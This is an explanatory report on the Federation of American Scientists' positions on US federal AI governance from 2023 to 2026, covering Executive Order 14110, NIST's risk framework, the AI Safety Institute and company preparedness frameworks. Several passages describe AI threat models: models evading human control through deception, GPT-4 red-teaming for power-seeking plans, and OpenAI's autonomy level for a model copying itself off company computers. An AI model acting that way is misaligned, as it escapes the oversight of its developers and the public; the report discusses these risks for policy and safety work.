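# The Federation of American Scientists on Federal AI Governance, 2023–2024

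## What was the Biden administration's AI agenda, and how did FAS receive the 2023 executive order?

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonpartisan science policy organisation in Washington, D.C. Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, founded it in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy. By 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*, it had nearly 2,500 members and had helped to pass the McMahon Act, which kept the American nuclear arsenal in civilian hands. FAS still works on nuclear weapons, and now also on climate, biological threats, education, government capacity and emerging technology, including AI.

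FAS has no official power, so it works by persuasion. It issues statements when the government acts, publishes memos proposing specific measures, sends formal comments to agencies and writes to Congress, often with allies. In April 2024, the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and four other groups organised a letter from more than 80 companies, universities and advocacy groups asking Congress to fund federal work on AI standards.

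### The federal agenda and whom it bound

The Biden administration developed its AI policy in stages, without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a guide to protecting the public when automated systems are used. In January 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and is not a regulator.

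Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was a much larger undertaking. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service summary, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, in eight areas that include safety, privacy, workers' interests and foreign relations. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, so it primarily binds officials. However, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), the order's full text, excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency". Biden could only encourage them to take part.

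The executive order mostly did not apply to private companies, with one large exception. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to instruct the Commerce Department to demand reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control through deception. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections for the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what the model does) and the results of red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly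 on biological sequence data. Harris and Jaikaran cite an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under the higher threshold, so hardly any models then in use would have qualified. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

The rest of the agenda grew out of the order. NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test advanced models and write guidance on them. AISI had no more power to regulate than NIST, as the Federation of American Scientists (2024) noted in July 2024 when it joined a letter asking the Senate to establish AISI in statute. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, published its guidance on agencies' own use of AI on 28 March 2024, the order's 150-day deadline. Kerry (2024), in *One year later, how has the White House AI Executive Order delivered*, considers this guidance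 perhaps the most consequential result of the order. OMB issued a second memorandum, on buying AI, in September.

Outsiders could influence much of this through formal comments, which are written responses to an agency's request for public views on a draft or a set of questions. When the agency has only questions so far, the request is called a request for information (RFI). NIST began its work under EO 14110 with an RFI, which American Action Forum's *Federal AI Action* describes as the first step toward guidance. NIST (2024) then invited comments on four drafts in May 2024. Anyone may comment, but NIST put all responses to the RFI on the public record and refused any that came with a request for confidentiality. Agency staff can reject a comment, so its influence depends on the strength of its argument, but it reaches them while they can still change the wording.

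### FAS's statement of 30 October 2023

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) responded on the day of the signing with *‘Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI’ is Necessary and Urgent* (2023). In it, chief executive Dan Correa applauded the administration and called the order "a significant step in the right direction". Divyansh Kaushik, then associate director for emerging technologies and national security, singled out red-teaming and the guidance to agencies on using powerful models, which he said showed "a proactive and prudent stance towards managing risks and rewards". Neither man identified any gaps or faults in the order.

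Correa also compared AI with atomic energy. He said FAS's founders organised because they understood what atomic energy could do, but "we don't think AI represents that kind of existential threat". He described AI as a fast-moving technology that has massive implications for society and demands attention, "especially when applied to government services". He did not argue for the distinction in the press release. His view differs somewhat from the order he was praising, which includes evasion of human control among the three dangers it uses to define a dual-use foundation model.

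The remark about government services fits the rest of the release. FAS presented EO 14110 as an order on "the federal government's use of artificial intelligence", and its summary mostly keeps to that subject, covering agencies' readiness to use AI, the federal AI workforce, the recruitment of foreign experts, and a new website, AI.gov. The summary is accurate on the workforce. Section 10.2 of the order provided for a "surge" of AI talent into government, with a task force within 45 days, a review of direct hiring within 60, and a pooled recruitment drive within 90.

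Other parts of the summary do not match the published text. The most important discrepancy is FAS's statement that large language models would have to go through red-teaming "before they can be used by federal workers", which the order does not require. Section 10.1 required OMB to give agencies recommendations on external testing, including red-teaming for generative AI. The mandatory safeguards in the same section applied to uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. They included practices such as public consultation, data quality checks, notice to those affected and human review of adverse decisions, but not red-teaming. The order also discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on generative AI and encouraged them to give staff access, with safeguards, at least for experiments and low-risk routine tasks. Its red-teaming obligations fell on developers, who had to report results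 to the government whether or not federal workers used their models.

FAS seems to have worked from press reports, or perhaps an earlier draft, without checking its summary against the final order, which would probably explain the error. Four days before the signing, Reuters' *White House to unveil AI executive order on Monday* (2023) relayed a Washington Post report that advanced models would have to undergo assessments "before they can be used by federal workers", the exact phrase FAS used. FAS also wrote that the Defense Department, the CIA, the FBI and others had six months to send the president assessments of how they could use AI. This is closer to the Post's advance account, as summarised in OODA Loop's *White House to Unveil Sweeping AI Executive Order Next Week*, than to the order, whose nearest provisions are cyber-defence pilot projects at two departments and a separate memorandum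 on national security. A companion brief that FAS published the same day still calls the order "upcoming" and places in "Section 4" some visa measures that ended up in section 5.

FAS also made smaller errors of the same sort. Its release mentioned a provision for "ongoing public comment" on open-source language models, but the order called for a single consultation and a report within 270 days. The release correctly referred to a "know your customer" framework, under which Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. But it omitted the order's main demand on private industry, which was that developers report their own training plans and test results.

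### Talent and visas

Kaushik had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University on reliable AI systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Divyansh Kaushik* page. The other theme of his statement was immigration, and he named three changes to visa policy. One was a modernised H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Another was an updated skills list for the J-1 exchange visa. Researchers whose country and field appear on that list must go home for two years before applying for most other kinds of visa status. The State Department had last revised the list in 2009, and FAS had already urged an update in May 2023. He also wanted domestic revalidation, which lets people renew a visa without leaving the United States.

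The companion brief, the Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, reports that about 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only 20% of them earned their first degree there. FAS estimated that domestic visa revalidation could affect almost 450,000 foreign students in science and engineering, many of whom would otherwise have to fly home for a ten-minute embassy interview. The brief also covers Schedule A, the Labor Department's list of shortage occupations, which had not changed since 1991. Employers hiring for a listed job can skip a certification process that takes 300 days on average. FAS went further than the order in places, proposing that officials use their discretion to admit elite AI researchers stuck in visa backlogs and recover green cards that had gone unused because of administrative failures.

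The 450,000 figure is roughly the number of people eligible for the scheme, not an estimate of how many would use it or stay in the country because of it. The 59% figure shows that American AI depends on people educated abroad, but not that visa rules limit their numbers. Sam Howell of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank, offered better evidence on visa rules the same day. In the collection of responses by CNAS (2023), Howell noted that 60% of foreign AI PhDs who trained in the United States and then left said visa problems had strongly influenced their decision.

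The order also required less than FAS's account suggests. The State Department only had to "consider" setting new criteria for the skills list, publishing an update and introducing a domestic renewal programme. The Labor Department only had to issue an RFI on Schedule A. Homeland Security did have to continue the H-1B rulemaking, but that was already under way. In its brief, FAS concedes that everything depends on what the agencies actually change and calls the RFI a "critical first step", but its press statement includes no such caution.

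### Other reactions on the same day

The Union of Concerned Scientists, another scientists' advocacy group, was less enthusiastic than FAS. In its *White House AI Executive Order Requires Federal Agencies to Set Standards* (2023), Jennifer Jones called the order "a good first step" that answered some vital questions but left others open. She wanted protection against disinformation, a defence of free and fair elections, and coordination with the communities AI was most likely to affect. She also asked how officials would use AI-generated information in their decisions, and proposed a White House report on AI and scientific integrity. FAS raised neither of these last two points, despite its interest in AI inside government.

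Paul Scharre, executive vice president of CNAS, focused on a requirement that FAS left out, which was that developers notify the government of powerful training runs and share red-team results. He counted it among the order's most consequential moves and thought that, with NIST's testing standards, it would ensure rigorous testing before public release. That overstates the order, which required companies to report on their tests but gave nobody the job of passing or failing a model. His colleague Tim Fist was more careful. He doubted that the government could block an unsafe release under its existing powers and pointed out that executive orders "cannot create new regulatory authorities"; stricter rules would probably have to wait for Congress.

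Fist's response has aged best of these. FAS had good reason to be pleased, because the order included measures it favoured on talent and visas, but nothing in its statement indicated that a later president could undo most of the order.

### Revocation, and what outlasted it

In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year on schedule. This is the administration's own count, and an official told to consider something can report the action as complete without changing anything.

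President Trump revoked EO 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with many other actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed officials to review all of that work and suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American AI dominance. It also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda.

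Much of Biden's AI agenda survived in some form. OMB replaced both memoranda in April 2025, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that agencies still had to have a chief AI officer and publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The inventory had a stronger legal basis than most of Biden's measures because Congress had written it into a statute in 2022. The AI RMF predated the order and remains in place. AISI continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name it received in June 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. The developers' reporting duty, however, lost the presidential instruction behind it. In June 2026, Trump chose a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government access to their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling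 for government access to frontier AI models*.

FAS briefly got part of what it wanted on visas. In December 2024 the State Department removed a number of countries from the J-1 skills list, so researchers from those countries no longer had to go home for two years, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). But FAS had argued for updating the skills on the list, and the Federal Register notice (2024) left them unchanged from 2009. H-1B policy then became much more restrictive. Forum Together's *Recent H1B Actions* (2026) describes a $100,000 fee, introduced in September 2025 to discourage use of the visa, and a proposed further charge that would exempt universities and nonprofit research organisations. In *High-skilled Immigration Policy*, FAS had earlier suggested spending part of the H-1B fees on science education and training for Americans.

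## What did FAS want from NIST and its risk management framework?

FAS began trying to shape the AI RMF while NIST was still drafting it. The framework is a guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it has four functions. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and what risks arise there. "Measure" means assessing those risks, with numbers or by judgment, and "manage" means acting on them. "Govern" covers the policies, responsibilities and habits that support the other three. A hospital considering software to flag patients at risk of sepsis might map the danger of missed cases, measure how often the software misses them on its own wards, and manage the problem by keeping nurses' routine checks. Governing would include deciding who can switch the software off. NIST also published a Playbook, a companion website that suggests actions for each function.

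NIST's voluntary framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so an organisation that follows it still chooses how much risk to accept. Two hospitals could find the same rate of missed cases, make opposite decisions about the software, and both be following NIST's guidance. FAS accepted this as a design choice, but much of what it asked of NIST was meant to make the guidance specific enough for someone to tell whether a developer had done enough.

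### The comment on the second draft

In 2022 the Federation of American Scientists sent NIST a formal comment on the second draft of the framework and the first draft of the Playbook. It praised NIST for acknowledging that existing methods of measuring and managing AI risk were inadequate, and asked for many changes.

FAS's smallest request was a one-word change. NIST's draft listed damage to reputation as a harm to organisations but not to individuals, and FAS wanted it under both. Its example was a chatbot that makes up something false about a real person, which can hurt that person without threatening their physical safety. FAS was right to notice the omission, and did so before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the final version, AI RMF 1.0, NIST added psychological safety and economic opportunity to the entry for individuals but still listed reputation only under organisations.

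FAS also objected to reporting accuracy as a single number. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time for nine-tenths of its users and 70% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which hides how badly it serves the smaller group. FAS wanted developers to keep accuracy for the worst-served group above an acceptable threshold, and to plan for diversity among the people who supply training data and test the system, much as the Food and Drug Administration had proposed for clinical trials. The final framework mentions breaking down accuracy results by segments of the data, but only as an option and with no minimum for any group. This is the closest match between FAS's main requests and the published text, but it doesn't prove that FAS influenced the framework, since other organisations also commented and researchers had recommended such breakdowns for years.

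The most technical part of the comment concerned explainability tools, which are meant to show why a model produced a given output. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour around one case, and saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. FAS warned that most such toolkits are unreliable and can create "a false sense of risk management and transparency". It pointed out that changing one pixel can produce a very different saliency map. The research it cited found faults in particular methods but did not show that most toolkits are unreliable. AI RMF 1.0 defines explainability and interpretability separately, a small step towards the clearer concepts FAS wanted, but it contains no warning about the tools.

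Three other requests had less success:

- FAS wanted the safety section renamed "Safety & Value Alignment", with a short description of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. NIST called the section "Safe" and added no such description.
- It wanted a much higher bar for police and defence uses. The Defense Department had issued guidelines for itself, but many police forces were buying facial recognition from outside vendors under a patchwork of local rules. NIST wrote the framework to apply to any sector and any use, and set no separate bar.
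- It wanted an update at least every 12 months. NIST promised regular reviews, but committed to a formal one only by 2028.

FAS's best point was about systems with no track record. The draft Playbook advised organisations to estimate the likelihood of harm from past uses of similar systems and from public incident reports. FAS replied that this would underestimate risks from the most advanced models, which can develop unprecedented abilities. It suggested that, where data were lacking, developers should put an upper bound on the possible harm, for example by limiting a system's influence until they could guarantee that the risk was low enough. It also asked NIST how to make a "go/no-go" decision when catastrophic risks might be present. AI RMF 1.0 advises developers to stop when such risks are present, but it gives no method for recognising them. This part of the comment is in slight tension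 with Correa's later remark that AI was not an existential threat like atomic energy, although a catastrophe can fall well short of being existential.

FAS also found some of the Playbook too vague to use, such as the advice to "collaboratively establish policies that address third-party AI systems and data". FAS suggested case studies, a version tailored to each user's answers to a few questions, and a single searchable, printable page.

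### Testing the framework on GPT-4

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, FAS applied the finished framework to a real case. FAS's *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up* (2023) assessed how well the company's steps fitted the framework, drawing on the model's system card, in which OpenAI described the risks it had found and what it had done about them. FAS did not suggest that OpenAI had used the framework.

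OpenAI's work on GPT-4 fitted the NIST framework fairly well. OpenAI mapped risks by choosing areas to investigate, based on where language models had already caused harm and where the impact seemed likely to be large. It measured them mainly through red-teaming by more than 50 outside experts, who checked whether GPT-4 would produce misinformation or biased answers, help someone make a pathogen, or form plans to gain power. It also ran quantitative tests on categories such as hate speech. To manage the risks, OpenAI relied mostly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people write examples of good answers and rate the model's own, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer.

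FAS did not conclude that GPT-4 was safe enough. The released model would still agree to write a program that calculated a person's attractiveness from their gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous emergent abilities, said its testing so far was insufficient. Another red-teamer, Aviv Ovadya, thought red-teaming alone was not enough. He proposed "violet teaming", in which a company works out how its model could damage an institution or public good, then uses the same model to help build defences.

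FAS thought NIST's guidance gave no way to judge whether OpenAI's efforts were adequate. NIST advised developers to "regularly" evaluate the costs of failure, but did not specify how often or what cost was too high. It asked them to decide whether a system achieves its "intended purpose", which makes sense for a tool that reads X-rays but much less for GPT-4, whose makers did not expect to know all its uses in advance. The advice to understand the setting in which a system will operate was hard to apply for the same reason. NIST also treated explainability as a core feature of trustworthy AI. GPT-4 could produce explanations of its answers, but nobody knew whether those explanations reflected how it had reached the answers.

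FAS's comparison covers mapping, measuring and managing, but it doesn't assess how OpenAI governed the release, meaning who made the decision and whether anyone inside the company could have stopped it. It also relies on OpenAI's own account. Even so, the comparison exposed a weakness in the framework. If a developer can match the framework's functions and still leave open whether its model is fit to release, following the framework is poor evidence of safety.

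FAS called the framework's lack of a risk tolerance a feature rather than a bug, but its recommendations were in tension with that view. It wanted NIST to supply metrics and benchmarks for judging whether developers had "adequately achieved" each function, and hoped regulators could later build on them. Defining "adequate" requires deciding, at least roughly, how much risk is acceptable. NIST could standardise how developers measure a danger and let Congress or a regulator set the limit, but FAS did not spell out this division of labour.

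Section 10232 of the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, had already authorised NIST to set up testbeds for trustworthy AI. FAS wanted Congress to fund a central set of voluntary testbeds for the most advanced models, perhaps building on Stanford's Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, an existing suite of tests. It also asked Congress for more money for NIST's work on these models generally, and asked AI companies to publish how their safeguards worked and where they could still fail.

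FAS also suggested that funders give grants only to AI projects that followed the practices in the framework. This would have made the voluntary guidance mandatory for some researchers. But funders checking compliance would have faced the same vague terms, and the burden would have fallen mainly on universities and smaller projects, because the companies building the largest models did not depend on research grants.

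### Money and a legal footing

By 2024 FAS was concentrating on NIST's capacity to do the work. In the April letter, FAS and its allies asked Congress to meet NIST's fiscal year 2025 request of $48 million for AI-related work, including work at the new AISI. "To pinch pennies now would be a shortsighted mistake," Correa said. FAS and its allies also objected to cuts in the previous budget.

The unusual mix of more than 80 signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligent AI. This breadth made the letter harder to dismiss, but it also reflects how little the request required of anyone. Companies could easily support more funding for NIST because it has no power to regulate them.

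In July the Federation of American Scientists joined 50 groups in a letter asking Congress to give AISI a basis in statute. Without one, a later administration could close or redirect the institute. The groups' main argument was commercial. Many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about its risks, and most could not develop their own tests. AISI would bring experts together to write voluntary standards, which would make adoption less risky. FAS disclosed that it was a member of the consortium of the institute it was defending. NIST launched the consortium of more than 200 organisations in February 2024 to help develop guidelines and measurements.

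FAS also proposed raising money through a nonprofit NIST Foundation, modeled on a similar one for the Energy Department, that could combine federal and private funds. In the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), members of both parties introduced a bill to create such a foundation, but the bill did not become law.

Congress gave the campaign little of what it wanted. It passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2025, only a year-long stopgap that kept most agencies near their 2024 funding, so NIST is unlikely to have received the full $48 million increase. It also did not put AISI into law in 2024. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for AISI's successor, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

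The idea of a statute came back in June 2026, when the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. According to Roll Call, he was also working on a wider draft that would override many state AI laws. Even if the bill passes, Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

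### Defending AISI under Trump

The danger of relying on an executive order became clear in early 2025. In February, after Trump had revoked EO 14110, Fortune (2025) reported fears that his administration would gut AISI. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, so gutting AISI would have been hard to reconcile with his views.

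The White House was then collecting views for an AI Action Plan, and FAS used its reply, *Securing American AI Leadership* (2025), to defend AISI. The reply called the institute "a key pillar of American AI excellence" and stressed that its model evaluations had broad industry support. FAS presented its proposals as building on the first Trump administration's work and argued that, without public trust, "AI adoption will stall". The argument was much the same as in the July 2024 letter, though the language suited the new audience.

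FAS also revived the idea of a NIST Foundation, asking the administration to have NIST study it and to support a bill. It returned to explainability, the subject of its 2022 warning, and proposed a national research initiative modeled on the Human Genome Project, with NIST developing the standards and benchmarks. This was more constructive than a caution in the framework would have been, but also far more expensive.

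AISI survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but with a different emphasis. According to NIST, the Action Plan assigned it to work with leading American developers. Many companies also wanted the institute to continue, so FAS can't take much credit for its survival.

### The centre in late 2026

CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the order's effects on NASA.

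According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models for hidden backdoors and opposes "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. Little of this resembles the concern for worst-served groups and individual reputations in FAS's 2022 comment. The consortium has also shifted its focus to innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation, according to NIST.

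In other respects the centre does roughly what FAS asked for in 2023. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release (CDO Magazine, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). This is close to the voluntary testbeds FAS had in mind. The centre is also working on the metrics. In November 2026 it invited comments by 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift" (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

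The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. It has no permanent director. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills the post as well. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, has told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, but its budget has not yet grown.

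The centre's independence is also in doubt. In August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, though NIST still lists its draft guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that month. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

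Supporters of moving the centre closer to the president think it could gain prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, who manages FAS's work on AI and emerging technology, told the Associated Press that she hoped the government would leave such policy to "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". A statute could help protect the centre's independence, but only if Congress wrote that protection into it. FAS's 2024 campaign had focused on securing the institute's existence and budget.

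## How did FAS think the most capable models should be tested and restrained?

FAS explained its views on the most capable models in two formal comments to NIST in 2024. The first, reproduced in full in FAS's *Scaling AI Safely*, answered the RFI that opened NIST's work under EO 14110. It dealt mainly with a new kind of company policy, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if its models prove to have particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic published one in September 2023, with help from the evaluation group now called METR, and named it a Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. FAS called both "preparedness frameworks" because "scaling policy" implies that developers will keep scaling up.

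In each case the developer tests its models for dangerous abilities and has to tighten its safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at the second of its AI Safety Levels, which required measures such as a published model card and an enforced usage policy. A model at the third level would need much stronger security. OpenAI rated models by category of risk. It would release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would keep developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower.

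### Nine criteria

FAS proposed nine criteria for a robust framework, adapted partly from the two companies' documents. It called the criteria aspirational and said no existing framework met most of them.

| FAS's criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the full range of catastrophic risks | Misuse and autonomy, but not persuasion | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, persuasion and unknown future risks |
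| State how much risk is acceptable | Not stated | Not stated |
| Define thresholds clearly, with numbers where possible | In words only | In words only |
| Describe the tests in detail | Detailed for autonomy, thin for misuse | A mock scorecard, not a full list of tests |
| Commit in advance to safeguards for each threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Make the safeguards strong enough | Not conservative enough | Not conservative enough |
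| Set up governance that enforces the commitments | A responsible officer and plans for pauses, but an emergency exemption | A dedicated team and an advisory group; the board can overrule management |
| Update the framework regularly | Yes | Yes |
| Publish most results and methods for riskier models | Where possible, sometimes after a delay | No commitment to publish scorecards |

FAS judged the frameworks "net-positive and should be encouraged" overall, but underspecified and not conservative enough. Its best example of these faults was OpenAI's "critical" level for autonomy, which included a model able to copy itself out of the company's computers under prevailing security. OpenAI promised enough safeguards to bring such a model back to "high" risk. FAS argued that a model able to escape could make every other safeguard useless, so a company should not train or possess one that came close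 to having that ability. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because better security might contain a model that prevailing security could not. But the company would need that better security before the model existed, and OpenAI's wording did not guarantee this.

Anthropic's third level had a similar weakness. It required security that would probably stop ordinary criminals from stealing the model's weights, but would only make theft expensive for a state. FAS wanted protection against both, since states might well seek a tool capable of catastrophic harm. It also objected to a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI recklessly, and left Anthropic to judge whether a rival was reckless enough.

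FAS suggested using the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, adjusted for later gains in efficiency, as an interim rule for which AI companies should write a framework. The rule was simple and spared small companies, since only a handful of developers were approaching the threshold. However, FAS acknowledged in the same comment that smaller models might turn out to be more capable, and the threshold would miss them unless someone kept revising it. The rule would also come too late if it applied only to models already trained, because a framework is supposed to help a company decide whether to train a model at all.

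### The missing measurements

The criterion on thresholds was the hardest to satisfy. Anthropic's third level covered a model that would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's "high" level for weapons covered one that gave "meaningfully improved assistance" to people with basic training. Reasonable people could disagree about what either phrase means, and a company facing expensive safeguards has a motive to decide that its model falls below the threshold. FAS therefore wanted thresholds "quantified robustly enough to hold developers accountable".

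But FAS also admitted that nobody had a standard, scientifically grounded way to measure catastrophic AI risk. A developer that put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 a year would have been guessing, and the precise figure could have made the guess look like knowledge. FAS saw at least part of this problem, since it asked for numbers only as far as possible and worried that developers might tick boxes that soon became obsolete instead of using their judgment. Other safety frameworks faced measurement difficulties too. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identifies six such problems in putting these frameworks into practice.

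The demand for numbers makes more sense for test results. A company could promise tighter security once novices using its model complete, say, half the steps of a difficult laboratory task. The figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise. The result still wouldn't show how much more likely an attack had become. OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested whether access to a model helped people with tasks related to biological threats. It had difficulty turning the results into "a meaningfully calibrated threshold for risk", an admission FAS quoted in its second comment to NIST.

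### Why FAS still wanted public policy

FAS's most important claim was that private commitments "cannot replace public policy". A company can rewrite its own framework, nobody can enforce it, and it doesn't bind the company's rivals. FAS compared the wider social risks of AI to climate change, where everyone's emissions add to the damage and no single company has enough reason to prevent it. It also feared that the frameworks would make developers look so responsible that policymakers would see less need to regulate them.

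FAS's worry that the frameworks might delay regulation is in tension with its conclusion that they were net positive. FAS gave good reasons for thinking the frameworks were better than nothing, since they committed companies to costly precautions and gave outsiders a standard to hold them to. But it did not compare the frameworks with the regulation they might delay. If the frameworks delayed a good law by several years, they could do more harm than good.

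### The draft guidance on misuse

In July 2024 AISI published NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse dual-use foundation models. FAS welcomed it as a more standardised and comprehensive version of the guidance companies had been writing for themselves. FAS particularly liked NIST's list of the records a developer should keep for every practice, which it considered more thorough than any comparable guidance and useful for outside audits.

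FAS also praised the advice to leave a margin of safety between a model's estimated risk and the most risk its developer would accept, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. This helps with the measurement problem because a developer that distrusts its estimate can stop earlier, but choosing the margin still requires some idea of how wrong the estimate might be.

FAS asked NIST to distinguish absolute risk from marginal risk. Absolute risk is the total risk of misuse that a model poses in a given setting, and marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a chatbot repeats dangerous instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk may be close to zero. FAS had used similar reasoning in its RFI response, where it judged that the best models of early 2024 did not raise catastrophic risk above the existing level.

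FAS was right to ask for measures of both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk alone can mislead if developers compare each new model only with the one before, because each might add only a little risk while ten of them together add a great deal. Measuring only absolute risk can lead a developer to restrict a model for information that is freely available elsewhere.

FAS also wanted broader tests. It asked NIST to consider a model's "available affordances", meaning the tools and opportunities it has for affecting the world. The same model may be much more dangerous when it can browse the web and run code than in a plain chat window. FAS wanted qualitative assessments alongside numerical benchmarks, and more involvement from people with direct experience of the relevant harms. It conceded that developers would struggle to build realistic benchmarks and keep them current.

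### "Adjust or halt"

FAS's most specific proposal concerned a sentence in Practice 2.2, where NIST advised developers to plan to "adjust deployment or development strategies" if the risk of misuse became unacceptable. NIST used stronger language in Practice 3.2, on the theft of models, telling developers to "adjust or halt further development" until they had the risk under control. It thus warned developers that they might have to stop if their security was poor, but mentioned only a change of strategy if their model turned out to be good at planning attacks.

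FAS proposed stronger wording for Practice 2.2 of NIST's guidance, under which developers would plan to "adjust or halt further development or deployment" if risks became unacceptable before adequate safeguards were available. The proposal had precedents. NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework already advised stopping when catastrophic risks were present, and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies had agreed that, in the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

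The new wording would have made stopping an explicit option without specifying when a developer should stop. A developer could always choose to adjust instead, or decide that its safeguards were adequate, a term FAS complained NIST had not defined. FAS's companion request was therefore more useful. FAS wanted developers to document how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable, considering how severe the harm could be, how likely it was and whether safeguards were feasible. A safety team or an outside auditor could then at least compare the company's later conduct with its written procedure.

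FAS found the advice on building safer models thin compared with the advice on security. It proposed adding two safeguards to NIST's list. One was repeated safety testing throughout development, so that a developer would not first discover a problem just before launch. The other was development and release in stages, with a fresh assessment before each increase in capability or access. Staged release gives a developer time to react only while it controls the model, because it cannot take back the weights after publishing them.

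FAS had also given NIST feedback on the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), a companion to the AI RMF for systems that produce text, images and other content. It now asked NIST to refer to the profile in the misuse guidance, especially the profile's advice on documenting how developers select training data and on monitoring a model's output in real time.

### Industry, MIRI and the second draft

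Other commenters disagreed with FAS about what NIST should do when the science was weak. The Software & Information Industry Association, which represents nearly 400 companies, wanted NIST to provide technical guidance where it existed and label other practices "aspirational", according to the association's summary of its comment (SIIA, 2024). It also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

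SIIA and FAS agreed that developers could not yet measure these risks well. FAS saw this as a reason for caution, while SIIA wanted to expect less of developers. SIIA had a point, because a company can't reliably follow an instruction that nobody knows how to carry out. But the least developed practices include some of the most important, such as predicting a model's dangerous abilities before training it, and labeling them "aspirational" would make them easy to skip. NIST could have marked the weak methods as unproven and still advised developers to leave a wide margin of safety when using them.

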